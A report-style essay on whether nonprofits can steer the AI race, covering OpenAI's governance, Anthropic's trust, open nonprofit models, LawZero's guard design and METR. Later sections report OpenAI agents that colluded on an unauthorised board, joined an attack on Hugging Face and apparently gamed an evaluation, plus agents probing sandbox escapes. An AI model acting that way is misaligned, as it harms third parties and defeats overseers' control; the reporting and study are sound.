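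AI companies are clearly competing, but a nonprofit could still be wrong about the particular rival it hoped to stop. It might overestimate how close a careless developer was to advanced AI, or assume that a foreign government was preparing an all-out project because its politicians talked about one. Independent tests of rivals' models and better information about their chips would help it check, and would cost far less than training a frontier model.

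A nonprofit that joined a race would also need to keep checking whether its reason for joining still held. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but very few of his colleagues did the same. By then they had a laboratory, a deadline and a nearly finished weapon, and many wanted to see whether it would work.

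## What happens to a nonprofit's control when it joins the race

A nonprofit that no longer sees a good reason to race must also be able to stop. By then it may depend on investors, employees and suppliers who want it to keep racing. OpenAI is the only nonprofit that has reached the front of the AI race, so it is the best evidence on whether a nonprofit can keep control of what it builds.

### What the founders planned

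In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with this exchange and compiles messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. The record is incomplete because the two sides in a dispute chose what to release.

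Altman wanted a foundation to own the technology and five people to decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk already had doubts about the structure and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it.

Musk thought announcing $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. According to OpenAI, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these come to about 14 per cent of the $1 billion.

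Competition raised OpenAI's costs before the organization had done any research. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. One member of the team had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

### Why donations were not enough

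We can't blame investors for all of OpenAI's later secrecy, because its leaders planned to become less open well before they had any investors. In January 2016 someone sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay arguing that open AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

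At first OpenAI could also refuse bad terms. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, if OpenAI would evaluate and promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the conditions and agreed to a $50 million deal that either side could leave at any time.

OpenAI's computing needs then grew quickly. In June 2017, Sutskever explained that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so academics could still compete with Google. Now a laboratory could combine hundreds of chips to run one experiment a hundred times as large. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times bigger. In July he wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. He believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10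 billion of hardware.

Within days, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was describing a path in which the nonprofit would become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. The founders spent that summer negotiating who would control the company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared a structure in which he could become a dictator through AGI. They didn't own any shares yet, but they also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had affected their judgement. They had thought their proposed equity was good enough and hadn't pushed on the question of control.

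Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, he later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI was therefore dependent even as a charity, because one donor could put its budget at risk.

The founders briefly went back to the nonprofit plan. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman saw a definite way to raise only tens of millions. The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency, but dropped the idea after some of the safety team objected and Musk refused to support it.

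In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute. He warned that OpenAI might be making things worse by publishing work that Google could immediately copy at larger scale. He thought becoming a for-profit might bring in enough money, but building a product would distract from research, and investors might push in the wrong directions. Brockman reported that the people he had met were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite for investments". By December Musk thought that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, writing, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

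The emails support OpenAI's claim that it changed its structure because it needed capital, although the founders were also interested in equity. OpenAI needed that much capital only because it was trying to match Google. A nonprofit that wanted to replicate Google's results two years after Google could have stayed a charity.

### A board seat for $30 million

One funder tried to influence OpenAI from inside. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). Karnofsky and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Karnofsky also planned to visit about once a week, encourage alignment research and press for serious analysis of future policy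 problems. Open Philanthropy would later ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

The foundation also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was then an OpenAI researcher and one of the foundation's technical advisers. These ties probably made it easier for Karnofsky to get OpenAI to listen to him and harder for him to oversee it with detachment.

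Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained validation as a safety project. If it hardly needed the money, the funder had little to threaten it with. Participants in the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* largely agree that OpenAI hardly needed the money. One recalls that Altman would have been happy to have Karnofsky on the board but didn't mind if he declined. Another thinks Karnofsky got the leadership to spend more time on safety and governance, but finds it very hard to show what any one director changed.

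Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board when it created its capped-profit company. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. His being on the board did not keep OpenAI a nonprofit, though he may have helped to get better terms.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced the new company in March 2019. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment.

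The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

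These legal protections were unusually strong, but OpenAI also needed far more from outsiders than it had in 2016. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Because OpenAI relied on this money and trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, it could no longer easily walk away from Microsoft.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had no vote and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

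Brockman resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Altman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

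Within five days, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left, including Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company together without him. They also handled the dismissal badly, giving the staff no examples of what Altman had done and having no long-term successor ready. Toner later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and employees might have seen the dismissal differently if they had known that at the time. This doesn't prove that any such dismissal would fail, because a better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to stand by its decision.

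### How control weakens

Suppose an organisation's value to its mission is proportional to its size. The board wants a change that would make whatever remains 1 + *g* times as useful, but a share *x* of the organisation would leave in response. The change is worth making only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *x*) > 1, or equivalently *g* > *x* / (1 − *x*)

If 10 per cent of staff would leave over a change the board imposes, the change must make the rest at least 11 per cent more useful to make up for the loss. If half would leave, it must make the rest twice as useful, and if 700 of 770 would leave, 11 times as useful. These thresholds are too low, because the people who leave may strengthen a rival.

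Staff can leave, investors can refuse to join the next funding round, and a cloud supplier can withhold the chips for the next training run. Losing investors matters a lot to a company whose costs multiply every year. None of these groups has to threaten anything, because directors can foresee the consequences and avoid decisions that would provoke them, in which case an outsider would see no conflict.

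The race makes it easier for employees and investors to leave. OpenAI's employees could threaten to resign because another rich company wanted to hire them immediately. Their threat would have been much weaker if OpenAI had been the only developer. Investors can likewise move their money to a competitor.

Investors and employees also depend on the organization. Microsoft had built products on OpenAI's models and would have lost a lot if the company had collapsed. Employees who resign may forfeit shares, unless a new employer compensates them. A board with two years of expenses in the bank can also survive an investor's refusal to provide more money for that long. A nonprofit with a large endowment would be safer than OpenAI was, but even with $1 billion a year, it would probably be well over a year behind the leaders.

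### The settlement of October 2025

After Altman's return, investors put more pressure on OpenAI to restructure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. In 2025, SoftBank could cut a planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. They were harder for OpenAI to resist than the nonprofit's own directors because they could challenge the conversion and didn't need OpenAI's money or models.

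OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps. The table shows how much difference that could make, assuming investors and employees would first have collected capped returns of $1 trillion, an invented figure. It leaves out the warrant.

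| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if the company ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse above that. The caps mattered most if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, which is what the founders wrote them for. The warrant would return some of that value, but only after an enormous rise in the share price.

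### What the Foundation can do now

The Foundation can appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights, so it doesn't depend on the Foundation keeping its 26 per cent stake. The settlement also requires the company, when making decisions about safety and security, to put them before financial considerations.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, before the settlement, and announced the change in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that the committee's chair, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings. Kolter said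 the committee could request delays until the company had reduced a risk. He wouldn't say whether it had ever requested one, because its proceedings are confidential.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment gives the committee someone who could understand and challenge the company's technical claims.

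Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that Bret Taylor chairs both. In a serious dispute, these directors would have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director in mid-2026.

The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict, because most of it is in OpenAI shares, which could lose value if the company delayed a model. If a delay had cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent in October 2025, the Foundation would have lost about $13 billion. It has promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, and it began with a $50 million fund for community organisations. Spending 5 per cent of $130 billion each year would give it an annual budget of $6.5 billion, close to the largest considered in this report. Selling shares gradually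 and investing the money elsewhere would reduce the conflict.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), one question was whether the founders' messages had created such a trust.

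The court didn't answer that question. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* noted that he might still appeal.

The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises, or that a donor could never enforce similar ones. A donor who wants a nonprofit to stay a nonprofit would be safer putting that condition in the grant agreement and acting quickly if the organisation breaks it.

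### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither the Foundation nor its safety committee had a visible part in any of these decisions.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training | Two weeks | The company |
| Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet new security controls | From 7 August | The company |
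| A large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | The company |
| Training of its most capable models | From late September to 1 October | The company |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead, in November | Its head of safety systems |

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model. It described the longer delays in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI attributed both decisions to its own safety rules, and neither post mentioned the Foundation or the committee. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns from the company's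 researchers.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had used teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI didn't say that the committee had approved the restart.

Kolter's committee may have been involved in private, since it has a confidentiality rule. It is also poorly suited to emergencies, because outside directors could hardly meet fast enough. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools that should alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. Those teams must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the committee had several weeks to consider the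 restart in August and the release of GPT-6.1, and a short public statement would have shown whether it had reviewed them.

### Anthropic's trust as a test

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, is a different attempt to protect a mission. Its trustees lose nothing personally from a delay, and they have no large endowment that falls in value with the share price. The OpenAI Foundation is weaker in this respect.

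The trust has the same problem with employees and suppliers. If it removed Anthropic's leaders, employees could follow them to a competitor, and Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to the companies that provide its computing. Investors can also resist more directly. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, so they would be important in any such dispute.

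Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. In February it dropped its pledge to pause even if its competitors didn't, which fits the view that competition weakens commitments whatever the legal structure. It also refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models, though refusing did it considerable harm, which shows that a company's leaders can protect a mission when they want to. The trust and management didn't publicly disagree in either case, so we don't know who would win if they did.

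The money Anthropic raised by going public might strengthen the trust for a while, because shareholders who sell in protest don't take that money back. But Anthropic may need more money, and its staff can leave at any time.

### Who changed whom

Someone who thinks OpenAI's strategy worked can point out that about $137 million in donations became a stake worth almost a thousand times as much. A nonprofit has the legal right to choose the directors of a leading AI company, and its committee can block a dangerous model. If OpenAI had refused investors in 2019, it would probably have become a respected but minor research group. The company also stopped profitable work in 2026, which is what its founders would have wanted from a careful developer.

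Others think the race had more effect on the nonprofit than the reverse. OpenAI's leaders gave up openness, then the nonprofit form and finally the caps on profit. They stopped emphasising the promise to step aside for a safer rival. The one time the board openly used its power against management, most of the directors responsible lost their seats.

Some current and former employees also say that OpenAI is rushing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that models were inadequately monitored during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet the release date. The employees were anonymous, and Marcus is a longstanding critic of the industry. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and made a similar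 complaint under his own name, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He said that sprinting from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices.

The public evidence favours this more pessimistic view. The Foundation has a real stake and real legal rights, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen it use those rights against the company's wishes since 2023. The pauses don't settle whether the Foundation can control the company, because OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack and had its own reasons to stop. Other leading developers also slowed down in August, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

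The committee's records would be the most useful evidence. OpenAI could publish, perhaps a year late, how often the committee asked for a delay, how often management had wanted to go ahead, and what happened next. The nonprofit's control would look much stronger if the committee had insisted on keeping the large training run paused in August while executives wanted to restart it, and mostly formal if the committee only heard about the decision afterwards.

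If OpenAI repeatedly paused sooner or for longer than other companies, such as Google, after similar incidents, the Foundation might be part of the reason. Appointing more directors who have no seat on the company's board, or funding research and regulation that the company opposed, could also be evidence of the Foundation's independence.

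## What nonprofits have achieved from behind the frontier

OpenAI reached the frontier only after it had taken investors' money and given up much of its openness. Other organisations with a public mission stayed behind it, spent far less and still changed some things. A few copied the leaders' models and published everything about the copies. LawZero and Current AI want to build AI that the leaders aren't building, while METR and the AI Futures Project try to influence the race without training models.

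### EleutherAI after GPT-3

EleutherAI never matched GPT-3, but it gave researchers models whose internals they could study. It released a model with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one with 6 billion that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Google lent it chips for the second model, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent it chips for the third, so EleutherAI needed some goodwill from companies even to replicate what companies had already done.

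In April 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of language models in eight sizes. The largest had only 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, but EleutherAI wasn't trying to catch up. It trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each during training. This lets researchers trace how a model's abilities developed, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4. If a Pythia model can recite a passage, they can find out when it learned to do so, what text it had been trained on by then, and whether a larger model learned it sooner.

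Researchers still value Pythia. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a similar set of small models in November 2026, it called Pythia very useful and said it wanted to update the idea.

EleutherAI has stopped building the largest open models it can, because organizations with much bigger budgets now do so. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, EleutherAI has hundreds of volunteers and maintains training software that even government agencies rely on. Companies have hired away some of its employees by tripling or quadrupling their pay.

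### Models from public supercomputers

BLOOM was a larger attempt to copy GPT-3. More than a thousand researchers joined the project, which was called BigScience and coordinated by the company Hugging Face. They trained the model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The run took about three and a half months on 384 chips, and the French state contributed computing worth around €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and could write in 46 human languages.

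BLOOM came out 26 months after GPT-3 and generally did worse in English, partly because less than a third of its training text was English. But the volunteers who built it documented their data and kept a public log of the training run, including the crashes. Some of them also measured its energy use and emissions, which companies rarely reported in any detail.

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a more recent public model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them. Mozilla notes that they released the weights, data and training code. By contrast, none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla compared included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source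 AI requires.

We can compare these models with the leaders by estimating how much computation each one took. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of text, so

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The last column of the table compares each model with a leading model of its time. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are third-party estimates.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens of text | Operations, in units of 10²² | Share of a leading model's |
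|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 | 11% of DeepMind's Gopher |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 39 | 15% of Google's PaLM |
| Pythia, largest | April 2023 | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 | 0.1% of GPT-4 |
| Apertus, larger | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 630 | about 10% of GPT-5 |
| Olmo 3, larger | November 2025 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 117 | about 2% of GPT-5 |

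Apertus used slightly more computation than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release. Yet before its later training, Apertus was only about as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model from July 2024 that wasn't at the frontier even then. Computation can't explain that difference. Moonshot had a more efficient design, put much more into later training, and may have distilled stronger models. The Swiss team behind Apertus also had other aims, so it spent computation on small languages and gave up data that a company might have used. Still, a nonprofit that budgets only for chips could end up much further behind than the roughly one year that the earlier lag formula gives for a tenth of the leader's computation.

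### Olmo and what it cost

Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has gone further than any other nonprofit in publishing how it builds its models. Its first OLMo model had 7 billion parameters. The team trained it once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips, and *OLMo* (2024) reports nearly identical results. That was useful to anyone who couldn't get Nvidia's chips. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the next generation, which went up to 32 billion parameters and competed with open-weight models of its size from Alibaba, Google and Meta.

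Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the larger model took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $2.75 million. The team then continued one part of the training for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model, Olmo 3.1. By the team's own tests, it was the best fully open model of its size.

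As with DeepSeek, the headline price leaves out a lot. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) adds up the final runs for both sizes of Olmo 3 and gets 1.49 million chip-hours, or about $3 million at the same price per chip-hour. But Ai2 also used about 4.9 million hours on slower AMD chips in Frontier, an American government supercomputer, just to generate training data. Development work and salaries were extra.

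The final training run for Olmo 3's larger model was not much smaller than some companies' runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts training for the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models from August 2025 at 2.1 million H100-hours, about one and a half times as many as for the Olmo model. Unlike Ai2, OpenAI could draw on what it had learned from its much larger closed models.

Ai2 also reacted too slowly to reasoning models even though it had been doing similar work, according to Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's later training, in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. The team had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July of 2025. Olmo 3 used about 2 per cent of GPT-5's computation, so the lag formula would put it a little over a year and a half behind the frontier.

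For many kinds of research, that lag doesn't matter. Outsiders have used Ai2's models and data to look for unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, to trace where a model's ability to reason came from, and to find human-written text that a model had reused. All of this is easier when researchers can search the training data. Lambert told Turing Post that open models would be the engine of AI research for the next decade because they allow exploration that companies can't really support.

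Ai2 counted more than 33 million downloads of its models and other releases by March 2026. By August the figure was over 50 million, according to AI Engineer. Software can download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of users.

### How Ai2 lost its model builders

In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned to work on AI at the largest scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that a nonprofit would struggle to work on models of that size. He thought the board needed to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

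Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, is a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. It had stopped giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and begun considering individual proposals instead. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the fund prefers applied AI to costly research on frontier models.

At least ten people then went to Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Farhadi now leads that team, and *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes his plans to build the company's own frontier models. Ai2 had in effect trained a team for a very rich competitor. Microsoft could have hired other people, so Ai2 probably sped up its work less than this suggests, but researchers who have built a strong model with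 few chips are hard to find.

Ai2 still has about $30 million a year from a five-year, $152 million project funded by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation, and it opened a new computing cluster in the spring. Its recent releases are small. The Olmicro models, published on 30 November 2026, range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A day later Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research assistant with 4 billion parameters. Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* says Ai2 built it on a model from Alibaba. It reportedly does research about as well as models a hundred times its size. Building on another company's model may be a better use of Ai2's money than another large training run, because Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part.

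Companies also pay for some of Ai2's applied work. Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

### Whether open copies help careless developers

Anyone can use a fully open model, including developers who care little about safety. The same is true of open data, such as the Pile, a large collection of text that EleutherAI published in 2020. Meta later used parts of it to train its first LLaMA model.

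Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, answered the worry in 2021. GPT-3 had already shown that such models were possible, he argued, and anyone with enough money could build one. A release would therefore mostly help people without money, such as academics and safety researchers. (Leahy has since campaigned against building superintelligence at all.)

I think the reply is stronger now than it was then, at least for the models themselves.

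A careless developer in 2026 can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than Olmo 3 or Apertus. But the companies that release strong weights usually keep their training recipes secret, so a weak follower could learn a good deal from Ai2's code and data. A strong follower probably wouldn't learn much, which is consistent with Cottier's estimate that a lack of open code had delayed Meta by only two weeks.

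The danger would grow if the nonprofit caught up. If it published a complete recipe for a frontier model, every follower would learn what the leaders are hiding. Alexander and Bostrom worried about this case.

### LawZero's AI without goals

LawZero is working on a different kind of AI from the leading developers. Its system, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025 because he thought frontier models were showing signs of deception and self-preservation.

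One use would be as a guard for ordinary AI agents:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as running a program.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause a particular kind of harm.
3. If the probability is above a limit that people have set, other software blocks the action.

A guard like this may not need to be as capable as the agent, because recognising a dangerous action can be easier than thinking of one. If so, LawZero could be useful even if its models were well behind the frontier. But a much stronger agent might find harmful actions that the guard would not recognise, and then LawZero would have to keep up with the leaders. People could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal. A company would still have to choose to install the guard and accept the delays and false alarms.

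In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's part at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing capacity in Canada (LawZero, 2026). If it spent the money over two years, its yearly budget would roughly match the smallest of the three considered here, which is far too little to train a frontier model in the usual way.

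LawZero's most concrete result so far is a theoretical paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presents a mathematical framework for arguing that such a predictor would be safe. The argument holds only if its assumptions do, and someone still has to show that a large trained network satisfies them.

The promise of C$300 million is itself an achievement, because Canada and Germany decided to pay for an alternative to the leading AI developers' approach. But it complicates LawZero's independence. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation became a nonprofit to insulate itself from both market and government pressures.

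### Current AI's public option

Current AI wants to provide free, open AI that doesn't belong to a company, especially for people whom existing products serve badly. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the example of a farmer in rural India who wants to identify a dying plant but doesn't speak English. A model far behind the frontier could help her.

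France provided Current AI's initial €100 million in early 2025. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and DeepMind also support it. Commitments now exceed $400 million, and the organisation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That would be $500 million a year, half the middle budget considered here. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, stresses that the backers are funders who don't expect a return.

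It had only just begun spending the money in July 2026, so there is little to judge yet. Its funding from DeepMind could become awkward if the public alternative took customers from Google.

### METR's measurements and its investigation

METR has had a lot of influence for an organisation with no model of its own. It runs on donations, and in 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding programme organised by TED. That would pay for less than four hours of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

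METR's time horizons have become a common way to describe AI progress. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate the lag between open-weight and closed models, and companies and governments cite the figures. But they have mostly drawn attention, and nobody has shown that a developer delayed a model because its time horizon was too long. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can't reliably measure the best models.

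There is better evidence that METR changed a decision in 2023. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, it thanked METR (known at the time as ARC Evals) for helping to develop the commitments. The nonprofit, which had never trained a frontier model, therefore deserves some of the credit for the policies that other companies copied.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is harder to assess. On 26 August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would score them, not to steal the answers.

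The public learned much more from this than it would have from OpenAI's word alone. But the report can't have caused OpenAI's two-week training pause, which OpenAI had announced eight days before METR published, and it didn't prevent OpenAI from restarting its largest run two days after publication. It may have influenced OpenAI's decision in November to give METR and three other organisations longer access.

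### Letters and scenarios

A public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Two months later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him in almost the same words. The letter may have helped make that language acceptable. We can't say it changed what the companies did, because OpenAI learned in the same month that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and that alone would have been a good reason to slow down.

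The AI Futures Project is a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and its developers race towards superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, but he is not known to have made any decision because of it. According to Axios, the Trump administration had only just come around to AI safety when the group published its next major proposal in 2026.

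That proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would advance over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. AI companies would also have to disclose nearly everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

No government has adopted the plan so far. Kokotajlo thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good even when the audience probably won't listen. Officials can also take up an unused proposal when an emergency makes them look for one, and writing proposals takes very few resources.

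A frightening scenario can have the opposite effect. Readers might conclude that the other side is about to win and that their own country should hurry, much as the Gaither Report persuaded American officials to build missiles faster.

### Money in politics

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute in six hours. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

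It spent $8.2 million of that against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, who lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the money may have helped defeat Bores without electing an opponent of regulation.

Groups that favour safety rules were spending too. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who has long worked on AI safety laws in California.

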